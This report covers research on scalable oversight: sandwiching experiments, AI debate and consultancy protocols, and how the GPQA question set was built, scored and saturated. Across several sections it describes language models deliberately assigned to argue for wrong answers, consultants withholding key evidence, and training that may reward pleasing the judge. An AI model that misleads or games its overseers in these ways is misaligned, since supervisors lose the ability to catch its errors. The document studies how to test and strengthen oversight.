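# GPQA's saturation and the search for new tests of human and AI supervision

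## How supervision of a stronger model is tested

GPQA, published in 2023, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It was intended partly for experiments in which people practise supervising AI systems that know more than they do. By 2026 the best models gave the official answer to about 96% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, its hardest subset, so it is no longer clear that GPQA works for this purpose.

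Developers train language models largely on feedback. A person, or a model standing in for one, scores outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This works as long as the scorer can tell good outputs from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of task. People can demonstrate the first kind. They cannot perform the second, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can still judge the result. With the third, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after seeing it explained. A move by the Go program AlphaZero is an example for anyone who plays much worse than AlphaZero. If the scorer marks a persuasive wrong answer as highly as a right one, training rewards the model for sounding right.

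Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor correctly judge the work of a stronger AI system. Testing such a method is awkward because someone has to know the right answers to tell whether the supervision worked, but a supervisor who already knows them doesn't need the method.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching, in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design. The model is sandwiched between non-experts, who supervise it, and experts, whose answers are treated as correct.

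The rest of this section uses a made-up chemistry question as an example. A chemist heats 2-bromo-2-methylbutane with potassium tert-butoxide, a strong base. The reaction removes a bromine atom and a neighbouring hydrogen from the molecule and leaves a double bond. Does the double bond form mostly (A) at the end of the carbon chain or (B) further in? The answer is A. A student who remembers only the usual textbook rule will say B, because that rule favours the inner position. The rule fails here because the base is too bulky to reach the inner hydrogen easily.

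In a sandwiching experiment, the expert might be an organic chemist and the non-expert a historian. The model has probably absorbed the relevant chemistry but does not reliably produce it. The historian can question the model, prompt it in different ways or even retrain it, and stops once convinced that its answers can be trusted. The chemist is not allowed to help during this stage, and the historian is not allowed to consult anything chemists have written. The chemist then looks at the results and judges how well the historian did. If the historian failed, the researchers change the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because no chemist will be able to check the results when a model is better than all of them.

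Few experiments use the full design. Bowman and colleagues themselves relaxed it in two ways: their participants could only chat with a fixed model, and an answer key replaced the expert group. Using a key is far cheaper and lets researchers test a supervision method on any question set with known answers, but they can't learn from it how much a real expert would have got out of the same model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also replaced the non-expert people with weaker language models, to save money and time. Many of the "judges" in later experiments are therefore small models, and it is a separate question whether they stand in well for people.

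The non-experts in a sandwiching experiment need to be chosen as carefully as the experts. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants from each of their two tasks. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the other four, and also beat the model. A participant who already outperforms the model can't show whether its help makes supervision possible. The researchers acknowledge that excluding such people has a drawback, because it also removes cases in which the model might not have helped.

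### Debate and consultancy

Sandwiching specifies who takes part and who scores the results, but not what the supervisor does with the model. Debate is the method that researchers have tested most on question sets like GPQA.

In Irving and colleagues' version, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each system is trained to maximise its chance of winning. On the chemistry question, one system might answer B and cite the textbook rule. Its opponent answers A and replies that the rule assumes a base small enough to reach the inner hydrogen. The first system must then argue that the base is small enough or that its size does not matter. Both claims are false, which makes them hard to defend convincingly. By the end, the historian has learned very little chemistry but may well have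 noticed which system ran out of replies. The method rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question to test by experiment in each setting.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect a lot from a weak judge. Let H be a judge that can only run quick (polynomial-time) checks on a question q. Alone, H settles the questions it can compute, H(q). If one system supplies an answer x for H to check, H can settle any question of the form ∃x H(q, x), "is there an answer that passes the check?", which is the complexity class NP. With an opponent who replies y, the form becomes

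∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

A debate with one answer and one objection tests whether some answer survives every objection. Each further turn adds another quantifier, and if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class computer scientists believe is far larger than NP. The judge sees only one path through the tree of possible arguments, and that path is good evidence only if each side picked its strongest move. If the critic is too weak to think of the bulky base, the historian is left with a confident case for B and nothing against it. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, which seems right, since neither historians nor language models play optimally.

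To test whether the opponent in a debate helps the judge, an experiment needs a version without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as that comparison. In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer, and the judge can ask the expert questions before deciding. The answer is assigned at random, so half the time the consultant has to argue for the wrong one. The paper also doubled the consultant's text allowance so that a round of consultancy could contain as much argument as a round of debate.

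The coin flip has two justifications. First, Michael and colleagues wanted a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (the standard method of training models on people's ratings), in which a model may learn to defend falsehoods that raters cannot detect. Second, with an even split, the judge learns nothing from the fact that the consultant is defending B, and a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%.

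Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy easy to beat, and people outside the laboratory don't seek advice from a system instructed to mislead them that often. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran open-choice protocols as well as these assigned-side ones. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would give if asked directly. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would give and the other has to take the opposite side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also let the second system choose. A proposer writes an answer, and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree with it.

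Open choice changes what a score means. Let p be the share of questions on which the consultant chooses correctly, a the judge's accuracy on those questions, and b the judge's accuracy on the rest. Then

judge accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

If a consultant is right on 90 of 100 questions and a historian accepts every answer, then a is 1 and b is 0, and the historian scores 90% without catching any mistakes. b, the share of the model's mistakes that the judge catches, is the number that matters, but it is measured here on only ten questions, and would be measured on only two if the consultant were right on 98.

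Assigning sides avoids this problem, since half the arguments are for wrong answers however good the model is. But a model told to defend B on the chemistry question argues for it whatever it believes, whereas a model that picks B by itself has missed the point about the base. The judge will probably find that question hard too, since Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions an open consultant gets wrong are harder than average. Michael and colleagues add that training current models to be helpful and honest may make them poor liars, so a judge who sees through their assigned lies has not shown much. Supervision is meant to catch mistakes that nobody planted, so open choice is the closer test, provided the model makes enough mistakes to measure how often the judge catches them.

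### The judge alone

Both protocols also need to be compared with the direct-answer baseline, which is the judge's accuracy with no help. Suppose the historian picks the right answer 70% of the time unaided, 60% after consultancy and 72% after reading debates. Debate then beats consultancy by 12 points but improves on the historian's unaided accuracy by only 2, for a lot of reading. A paper can report that debate beats consultancy without showing that it also beats the baseline.

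The baseline also shows whether the supervisor is weaker than the model it supervises. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the "naive" judges, who work without advice, score below the expert models, so they have something to gain from the exchange. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, include the baseline in the main experiment by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate. The two answers show which judges corrected a wrong answer after the debate and which abandoned a correct one.

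Elasky and colleagues distinguish between asking the historian to solve the problem and asking the historian whether the model's answer, shown without any argument for it, is correct. The first measures how hard the problem is for historians, while the second is closer to what a supervisor does when scoring a model's work. The two scores can differ because someone who could never have produced an answer can sometimes still see that it is wrong.

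### Two ways to make a judge weaker

The historian faces a capability gap, because the model has knowledge and skill that the historian lacks. An experimenter can also create an information gap by hiding something from the judge. If the question came with a laboratory report giving the measured proportions of the two products, and only the debaters could read it, even a judge who was a first-rate chemist could be at a disadvantage.

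Michael and colleagues built their experiment on an information gap. Their debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judges had not, and the debaters could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The attraction is control. Nobody can work out from general knowledge what happens in an invented story, and a judge does not get any better at it by being clever. (An AI judge may have met the story in its training data, a risk the paper mentions.)

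The drawback is that a verified quotation settles a dispute, which arguments about chemistry seldom do. Once a debater quotes the line with the measured proportions, the historian only has to read it. Elasky and colleagues therefore suspect that some of debate's gains on hidden texts come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear how their result carries over to gaps in reasoning or in broader knowledge. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap should ideally come from differences in capability, since that is how people will fall short of very strong AI systems. That is surely the right goal, but a capability gap is harder to maintain because it is specific to a judge, a model and a set of questions, and researchers have to measure it again whenever the judge or the model changes.

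### What the question set has to supply

A question set can stop being useful even though nobody has altered a word of it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation by two conditions: the scores of the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the highest score the test seems to allow. For the first condition they compare the gap between the best model's score s₁ and the fifth-best's, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

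R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation index = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means that differences between the top scores are mostly noise. To keep very large tests from dominating, the index treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. On a 400-question test with top scores of 95% and 92%, the standard error is about 7.8 points. R, the 3-point gap divided by that error, is 0.39, which gives an index of 0.86. This is classed as high.

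In this report, a test is saturated when it no longer separates the best models and no longer shows their errors. Reaching human level is not saturation, since models can surpass the experts and still differ from one another. Nor is a tie at a low score, which is called stagnation. The difference between stagnation and saturation matters more for supervision research than for ranking models. Five models tied at 60% can't be ranked, but they give a judge plenty of wrong answers to catch, whereas five tied at 97% give the judge very few.

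The answer key has to be right as well. If the key to the chemistry question mistakenly listed B, a historian would lose a point for following the better argument and gain one for following the worse. Michael and colleagues told their judges to pick the answer the question writer had marked correct, and they admit that on flawed questions this turns a debate into guesswork about the writer.

The tests described so far use fixed models, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. A training experiment also needs a task that leaves room for improvement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) wanted a task on which the starting model still had a lot to learn, both in solving problems and in criticising solutions, and on which the judge was not already near-perfect. Otherwise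 training has nothing to improve, and the experiment can't show whether the method works. They kept the answer key out of the training and used it only to check whether the model was getting better at the task or just better at pleasing the judge. Their model began slightly below the judge and overtook it early on, so the capability gap can open during training.

The designs therefore ask for different things from a question set.

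| Design | Judge who does not know the answer | Model that knows more than the judge | Model that still makes real errors | Trustworthy key | Room for improvement in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching with an expert group | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the experts do the marking | Only if the non-experts retrain the model |
| Sandwiching with a key and a fixed model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
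| Debate or consultancy, assigned sides, capability gap | Yes | Yes | No, half the consultants and one debater in each pair defend a wrong answer | Yes | No |
| Debate or consultancy, assigned sides, information gap | Yes, as long as the text stays hidden | The hidden text supplies this | No, for the same reason | Yes | No |
| Debate or consultancy, open choice | Yes | Yes | Yes, and enough of them to count | Yes | No |
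| Debate as a training method | Yes, at least on many questions | Yes, by the later stages of training | Yes | Yes, for measuring only | Yes, for solver and critic |

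## 2022 to 2023: from hidden stories to questions only experts can answer

In 2022 sandwiching was still an untested proposal, and it was not obvious that any existing question set would suit it. People had to do badly on the questions when working alone, but better with help from a model that was itself often wrong. Bowman and colleagues wanted to find out whether both conditions held.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

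Bowman and colleagues tried two question sets. One was MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, mostly from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The other was *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. Most educated adults can answer these questions after reading the text, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes, so the "non-experts" on this set were just people without enough time to read the text.

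The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied five people for each set. Each person answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then a different 100 without it. The interface did not pass the question on to the assistant, so participants had to decide what to ask. They could also reset the conversation if they suspected the assistant was repeating an earlier mistake.

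| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes for people) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

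On both MMLU and QuALITY, people working with the assistant beat the assistant's best score by about ten points. They outscored people working alone by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY.

The participants' notes suggest that the gain came from learning when to trust the assistant and how to check its answers. On MMLU they learned to trust it on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer would not affect its later replies. Others asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the assistant in between, and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY the most reliable method was to ask for a quotation and then search the story for it.

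Their confidence rose more than their accuracy did. On MMLU, average confidence went from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it, while accuracy went from 57% to 75%. For 84 of the MMLU questions, the pooled answer of the four participants carried the highest possible confidence, 99%, and on those it was right 81% of the time. For supervision this is arguably the more important number, since a supervisor who is nearly certain and wrong one time in five will pass a lot of bad work. Bowman and colleagues say plainly that the method is not good enough for high-stakes use. They had also shown participants the right answer after every question, which nobody could do when supervising a model on questions without known answers. (It seems to have made little difference, as accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.)

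Their main conclusion was that researchers could already study scalable oversight on existing question sets. That seems fair, but neither set fitted the design very well. On MMLU, the model asked directly did no better than one person alone, and four people pooling their votes matched its best score, so it was hardly better than the non-experts. The expert score of 90% was a guess by MMLU's makers about what a committee of specialists would achieve. QuALITY had a clearer gap, but it depended on the time limit. The participant whom the researchers excluded on this set, apparently a very fast reader, scored 89% alone within the five minutes.

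### Debating a story the judge cannot read

Earlier debate experiments on QuALITY gave judges 90 seconds with the text, and debate did not help. Michael and colleagues, from the New York University (NYU) group that built QuALITY, removed the time limit and hid the story from the judge. They suspect the earlier judges paid little attention to the arguments because they could learn as much by skimming the text. The earlier debates were also very short, and the judges could not ask questions.

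The questions came from the harder half of QuALITY. Pang and colleagues had tested each question on five people, who got 40 seconds with the text and 5 more seconds to answer. A question counted as hard if most of them got it wrong. Michael and colleagues then kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. They also cut the four options down to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

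Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from the university's debating team, and they served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for more. The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1.

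Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. In 91% of the debates, they began with probabilities between 45% and 55%, so the direct-answer baseline was close to 50%. The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%, because the debaters thought some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong official answer. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies. On the scoring rule above, debate judges averaged −0.89 and consultancy judges −1.24. Consultancy judges would have scored better by assigning each answer 50% at the start and stopping there.

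Michael and colleagues also examined why judges reached wrong verdicts. In 52% of the failed consultancies, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer withheld the key evidence, and the judge never managed to extract it. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. But in 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not made good use of the story, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could rebut the other. These debating errors should become rarer with better debaters and more patient judges.

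When GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters and people still judged, debate lost its advantage, with accuracy of 78% compared with 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor advocate for wrong answers. In consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. Michael and colleagues see a trend in which debate improves and consultancy gets worse as debaters become more skilled. The accuracy figures alone support this only weakly, because neither GPT-4 result differs significantly from either human one. The team also added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through data collection. The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy has stronger statistical support (p = 0.04), but it comes from 250 sessions among a small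 group of people who became familiar with the game over several months.

### What a hidden story leaves out

The same nineteen people played both roles, so the "expert" in one debate could be the "non-expert" in the next. The only difference between them was half an hour of reading. A historian could learn everything the debaters knew by reading the story, but could not become an organic chemist in half an hour.

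A hidden story can support only a limited amount of debate. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk given that December, pointed out that the debaters quote a little more of the story in every turn, so if the debate runs long enough, the judge can read the whole story and ignore them. This would take about 55 rounds, since the stories averaged 27,700 characters and the two debaters could quote 500 characters per round between them. The actual debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues foresaw this problem, so their scoring rule penalizes judges for every extra round. The penalty keeps most of the story hidden, but it also means that nobody can use these stories to test how a patient judge would handle a long and difficult argument.

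The stories are also on the web, so the researchers had to keep the judges off the internet. A real supervisor would presumably look things up, and a supervision method should still be useful to someone who can do so.

Researchers used hidden texts anyway because the alternatives were hard to build. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) called hidden texts a common proxy and said it is hard to devise repeatable tests in which non-experts try to reach expert performance. For its next test, the NYU group wanted questions on which, in the words of Bowman's slides, "smart, careful, well-resourced judges still need to rely on the debaters".

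### How GPQA was built

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. According to Bowman, it was mainly the work of David Rein at NYU. Its procedure resembles QuALITY's, in which some people wrote questions, others checked that the questions had a right answer, and a third group checked that they were hard. QuALITY's third group was people in a hurry, while GPQA used highly trained scientists from outside the question's field, with access to the web.

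The question writers had PhD-level training in a subfield of biology, physics or chemistry. Most of this account of the later steps comes from a post on NYU's website by one of GPQA's creators, *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*. Two other experts in the writer's field tried to answer each question. The writer could revise the question only once, after the first expert had responded, so a flaw that only the second expert noticed could stay in. Three non-experts then tried the same question. A physicist counts as a non-expert on a chemistry question.

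GPQA offered these non-experts large bonuses for correct answers, because low scores from people who gave up quickly would not show that the questions were hard. The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, which suggests that the answers are not easy to find by searching the web.

The whole set cost about $120,000, not counting the creator's own salary, and the NYU post gives a rough breakdown of the time that the money bought:

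- 30 minutes for writing the question
- 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks
- 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert checks

That adds up to two hours per question. At nearly $100 an hour, a question cost almost $200, compared with $9.10 for a QuALITY question. (The non-experts actually took longer than the budget assumes, and according to the post, the real numbers only roughly average out to these.) Recruiting was also difficult, because people with deep expertise mostly have good jobs and don't need the money.

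Bowman's talk included a sample question about how many distinct isomers a series of reactions produces. One of the clues is that an intermediate compound is bright yellow. Bowman guessed that many papers on these compounds don't mention their colour, so a physicist could find the right literature and still not understand the clue. A working chemist might recognise the compound immediately. The group looked for questions that depend on difficult concepts and on this kind of practical knowledge, which is the part of expertise a judge is least likely to learn from a search engine.

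### Reading the launch scores

The best-known accuracy figures for GPQA are 65% for experts, 34% for non-experts and 39% for GPT-4 with web search. The expert figure covers all submitted questions, before filtering. In a quarter of the cases where an expert validator disagreed with the question's writer, the validator then admitted or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the expert figure to 74%. In some of the remaining disagreements, the official answer may be wrong.

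All three scores look higher than they are, because each question has four options and a random guesser gets 25%. Suppose that someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Then

score = k + 0.25(1 − k), so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75.

This gives about 53% for the experts, 12% for the non-experts and 19% for GPT-4. The correction is crude because people and models can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer. Still, it shows that the non-experts gained very little from half an hour with a search engine and GPT-4 was only slightly ahead of them.

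Experimenters mostly use Diamond. A question qualifies if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Because these answers helped decide which questions were included, the validators' scores on Diamond can't be used to measure how hard its questions are for experts.

Let d be the share of Diamond questions on which one of the two experts slipped. The validators' accuracy on Diamond is then

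1 − d/2,

which is 90% if d is 20%, and can't fall below 50% however hard the questions are.

The experts' familiar 65% therefore doesn't describe Diamond, although people often cite the two together. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, for example, includes both that figure and the non-experts' 34% in its description of the 198 questions, above a ranking of models.

A fair human score for Diamond has to come from people who played no part in choosing the questions. Pang and colleagues had done this for QuALITY by recruiting new readers, whose answers did not affect the key and who scored 89.1% on the hard half. OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions so that it could compare its model with people, according to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). A press report in Human Progress, *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, puts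 the experts' score at just under 70%. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how closely it matched experts to questions or what it paid them for correct answers, so a well-motivated specialist in exactly the right subfield might do better. But 70% is a more believable estimate of expert performance on Diamond than any figure derived from the validators.

The difference matters a good deal in a sandwiching experiment, because if experts score 70% rather than 90%, non-experts have a smaller gap to close and there is less room for the model to score between the two groups.

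### A test without debaters

GPQA gave the NYU group the judges it wanted, clever people who would still need help with the questions even with web access and plenty of time. The difficulty was providing that help. GPT-4's score of 39% lies between those of the non-experts and the experts, as sandwiching requires, but a debater also has to argue for its answer. Assigning a debater the right answer does not tell it why that answer is right, and on most GPQA questions GPT-4 would probably not have known. Its opponent would have known no more, and the judge would have had to choose between two improvised arguments.

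GPT-4 had been a clumsy debater even on QuALITY, where it could see the text. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated something already quoted, compared with 3% when people debated. Anthropic had begun training its model Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions before an AI judge, with each side writing one long argument. According to Bowman's slides, the judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78% during training. This was encouraging, but QuALITY was the easier set, and its debaters had a story to quote from.

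Human experts could have debated GPQA questions instead, as students had debated the stories. But each debate would have needed two specialists from the same subfield, paid close to $100 an hour, and the NYU experiment had taken months of regular sessions with students.

In the slides for a talk, Bowman concluded that full demonstrations with AI debaters on GPQA "will need to wait for better LLMs". During the talk, Bowman expected such models in the not too distant future, "hopefully and not hopefully", and said the group would run the experiments then.

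## 2024: the first debate experiments on GPQA

In early 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) showed that newer models could at least debate the QuALITY stories well. Later that year, Google DeepMind tried debate on GPQA itself.

### Better debaters on the hidden stories

Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge and kept two answers per question, as Michael and colleagues had done. The debaters were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which argued for three rounds with up to 150 words per turn. Consultants got 300 words, so judges read about as much in a consultancy as in a debate. To make the arguments more persuasive without training, the researchers sampled 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The human judges were 21 paid annotators, who got no feedback on their verdicts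 after an initial training phase.

| Judge | Alone, without the story | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (readers in the original QuALITY study) |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

With human judges, debate beat consultancy by ten points, an advantage that Michael and colleagues had not found when GPT-4 did the debating.

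Khan and colleagues also asked whether more persuasive debaters help or hurt the judge. They gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ in a share

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

of their debates. The debaters in the main experiment had a rating 141 points above a basic Claude 2.1 debater, so they should beat it about 69% of the time. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' rating. In consultancy the reverse happened, and more persuasive consultants left the judge less accurate. This matters for training, because a developer can reward a model for winning debates without knowing any of the right answers. If winning more often also makes the judge more accurate, that reward pushes in the right direction.

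However, the judges may not have been following the arguments. The language-model judge did better when the debaters could only quote the story than when it saw their arguments as well, and it did worse with arguments alone. The arguments therefore seem to have helped the side with the wrong answer. Extra rounds did not make the model judge more accurate, and being able to question the debaters did not help human judges.

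Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test debate without verified quotations, where a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. They add that stronger models may know things that no tool can easily verify. Most of what a debater knows on GPQA is of this kind.

### GPQA with and without a text to quote

Kenton and colleagues ran debate and consultancy on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three tasks involved a text hidden from the judge: QuALITY, a version of GPQA, and a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. In five "closed" tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These were MMLU, school mathematics, formal logic, the ordinary GPQA, and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The ninth task combined text and images.

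They drew on the full GPQA set, not just Diamond, and reduced each question to the right answer and one wrong answer picked at random. A judge who guesses therefore scores 50%. Picking the wrong answer at random also makes some questions easier than their four-option originals, because the most tempting wrong answer is often gone. (Khan and colleagues had deliberately kept the most tempting one.)

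For the hidden-text version, the researchers used the detailed explanation of the right answer that GPQA's writers had supplied with each question. The debaters could read the explanation and quote from it, and software marked the genuine quotations for the judge. This removed the obstacle of 2023, because a debater assigned the right answer could now look up why it was right.

An expert explanation is an odd text to debate because it sets out the conclusion and the reasoning behind it, whereas a QuALITY story contains evidence for the reader to interpret. One debater has to defend a wrong answer using a text written to show that another answer is right. The judge may need to do little more than notice which answer the quotations support. This version is useful for comparison with ordinary GPQA, because the subject matter is the same and the main difference is whether the debaters have a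 text to quote.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a strong Google model, played all the debaters and consultants. Debates lasted three rounds, with both sides writing at the same time, and the model picked the most persuasive of four drafts for each turn. Four models took turns as the judge:

- Gemma 7B, a small open model and the weakest of the four
- GPT-3.5
- Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was about as good a judge as GPT-3.5
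- Gemini 1.5 Pro itself

Every question went through consultancy twice, once with the consultant defending each answer.

### Debate against the judge's own answer

Debate beat consultancy on both the closed tasks and those with a hidden text, but it did much less well against the direct-answer baseline. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy alone, pooling the tasks of each type.

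| Judge | Closed tasks, including ordinary GPQA | Hidden-text tasks, including GPQA with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse after debate | No better |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Better |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse after debate | Better |

Even on the hidden-text tasks, all four judges did best when they could read the text. On the closed tasks, only GPT-3.5 improved, and its gain is weak evidence. Kenton and colleagues consider two of the four judges informative about oversight, and a standard correction for testing two judges would require a p-value below 0.025.

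The results for GPQA alone are less clear. Kenton and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy on all their tasks, which would include both versions of GPQA. They compare debate with the direct-answer baseline on each task in appendix charts, but they don't print the accuracies, and their significance tests for this comparison cover only the pooled tasks. With a sample of 128 questions and a judge scoring around 60%, the 95% margin of error is more than eight points either way, so a gain of four or five points on GPQA could easily be noise. Michael, who helped create GPQA, summarized the DeepMind work as getting no positive results for debate on closed-book tasks like GPQA and MMLU. This is slightly harsher than the pooled figures justify, given GPT-3.5's gain, but it seems fair for GPQA.

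Simple arithmetic shows how debate can beat consultancy and still not help. Suppose that a judge working alone is right on a share q of the questions. After reading the arguments, the judge lets them decide on a share w of the questions and keeps its own answer on the rest. If the arguments lead it to the right answer a share r of the time, then

judge accuracy = w·r + (1 − w)·q.

In consultancy with assigned sides, a judge who can't tell good arguments from bad has an r of 50%. If w is the same in both formats, debate beats consultancy when its r exceeds 50%, but it beats the judge alone only when its r exceeds q. Suppose a judge has a q of 65% and lets the arguments decide half the time. If r is 60% in debate, the judge scores 62.5% after debates, 57.5% after consultancies and 65% without reading any arguments.

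When the judge can't see the story needed to answer, the baseline accuracy q is close to 50%, so a debate that beats consultancy will usually beat the baseline too. On closed tasks q is often higher, so a debate can beat consultancy without beating the baseline. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later study of code and logic problems, also describes earlier results as small or null in some settings where the judge can see the whole problem.

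GPQA is a special case because weak judges know so little about it. A judge who knew about 19% of the answers, as GPT-4 did at launch, and guessed the rest would score about 60% with two options. The weaker judges here were probably closer to 50% without the arguments, so the arguments did not need to be very informative to raise their accuracy. If they didn't help, the likely reasons are that the debaters did not understand the science well enough to argue it, or that the judges could not follow them when they did.

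Some evidence supports the second reason, though it comes from other tasks. Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates in which the strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The debater with the right answer had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge had failed to act on it. The researchers also suspect that the judges' training put debate at a disadvantage, because developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, so judging a debate is less familiar to them.

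When Gemini 1.5 Pro judges debates on a closed task, the debaters have no expertise that it lacks, because they are copies of it. They can only remind it of something or make it think longer. Such an experiment can test whether a model improves its own answers by arguing with itself, but it doesn't test oversight by a weaker supervisor. Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate after debates, but neither a drop nor a gain in its accuracy would be evidence of whether debate works as oversight. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan's team had also tried debate on a few tasks without hidden texts and found no improvement, but only with judges as strong as the debaters. On hidden-text tasks, a judge of equal strength is still informative, because the missing text puts it at a disadvantage.

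Gemma 7B, by contrast, was too weak for debates to help it, even when the debaters could quote the answer's explanation. A supervisor has to be weaker than the model it supervises but still able to follow an argument. Of the four judges, only GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro fit that description.

### When the model defends its own answer

Kenton and colleagues reused their existing debates and consultancies for the open-choice protocols. They first asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the model had been assigned the answer it gave. For open debate, they labelled the debater assigned that answer the "protagonist".

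The method requires few resources, but the consultants did not behave like ordinary assistants. Their instructions still described winning as "the primary objective, not absolute honesty". An assistant free to express doubt might have given the judge more warning when it was unsure.

In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so it was very accurate when the consultant was right and very inaccurate when the consultant was wrong. In open debate, the judge sided with the protagonist less often, which made it slightly less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when the protagonist was wrong.

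Overall accuracy barely shows this difference. Suppose that the strong model is right on 84% of the questions. A judge who accepts 90% of a consultant's answers, right or wrong, scores

0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 77%.

If debate lowers its acceptance of right answers to 82% but lets it reject 40% of the wrong ones, it scores

0.84 × 0.82 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 75%.

These acceptance rates are invented, but the pattern resembles the real one. The second judge has the lower score but catches four times as many mistakes. In the actual experiment, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate on the hidden-text tasks. On the closed tasks, the best debate judge scored the same with consultancy, and the weaker judges scored lower with debate than with consultancy. The debate verdicts are probably still better for training the strong model, since a judge who approves nearly all of a model's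 mistakes will reinforce them.

The judges became much more likely to reject wrong answers and only slightly more likely to reject right ones, so they do not seem to have caught more mistakes just by rejecting more of everything. But the arguments may not have caused the improvement. A consultant can persuade a judge to abandon a correct answer. In a debate, two opposing arguments may roughly cancel out and leave the judge with its original answer, which is more likely to match the strong model's when the strong model is right. This would explain how debate can look much better than consultancy at exposing errors while improving little or not at all on the judge alone.

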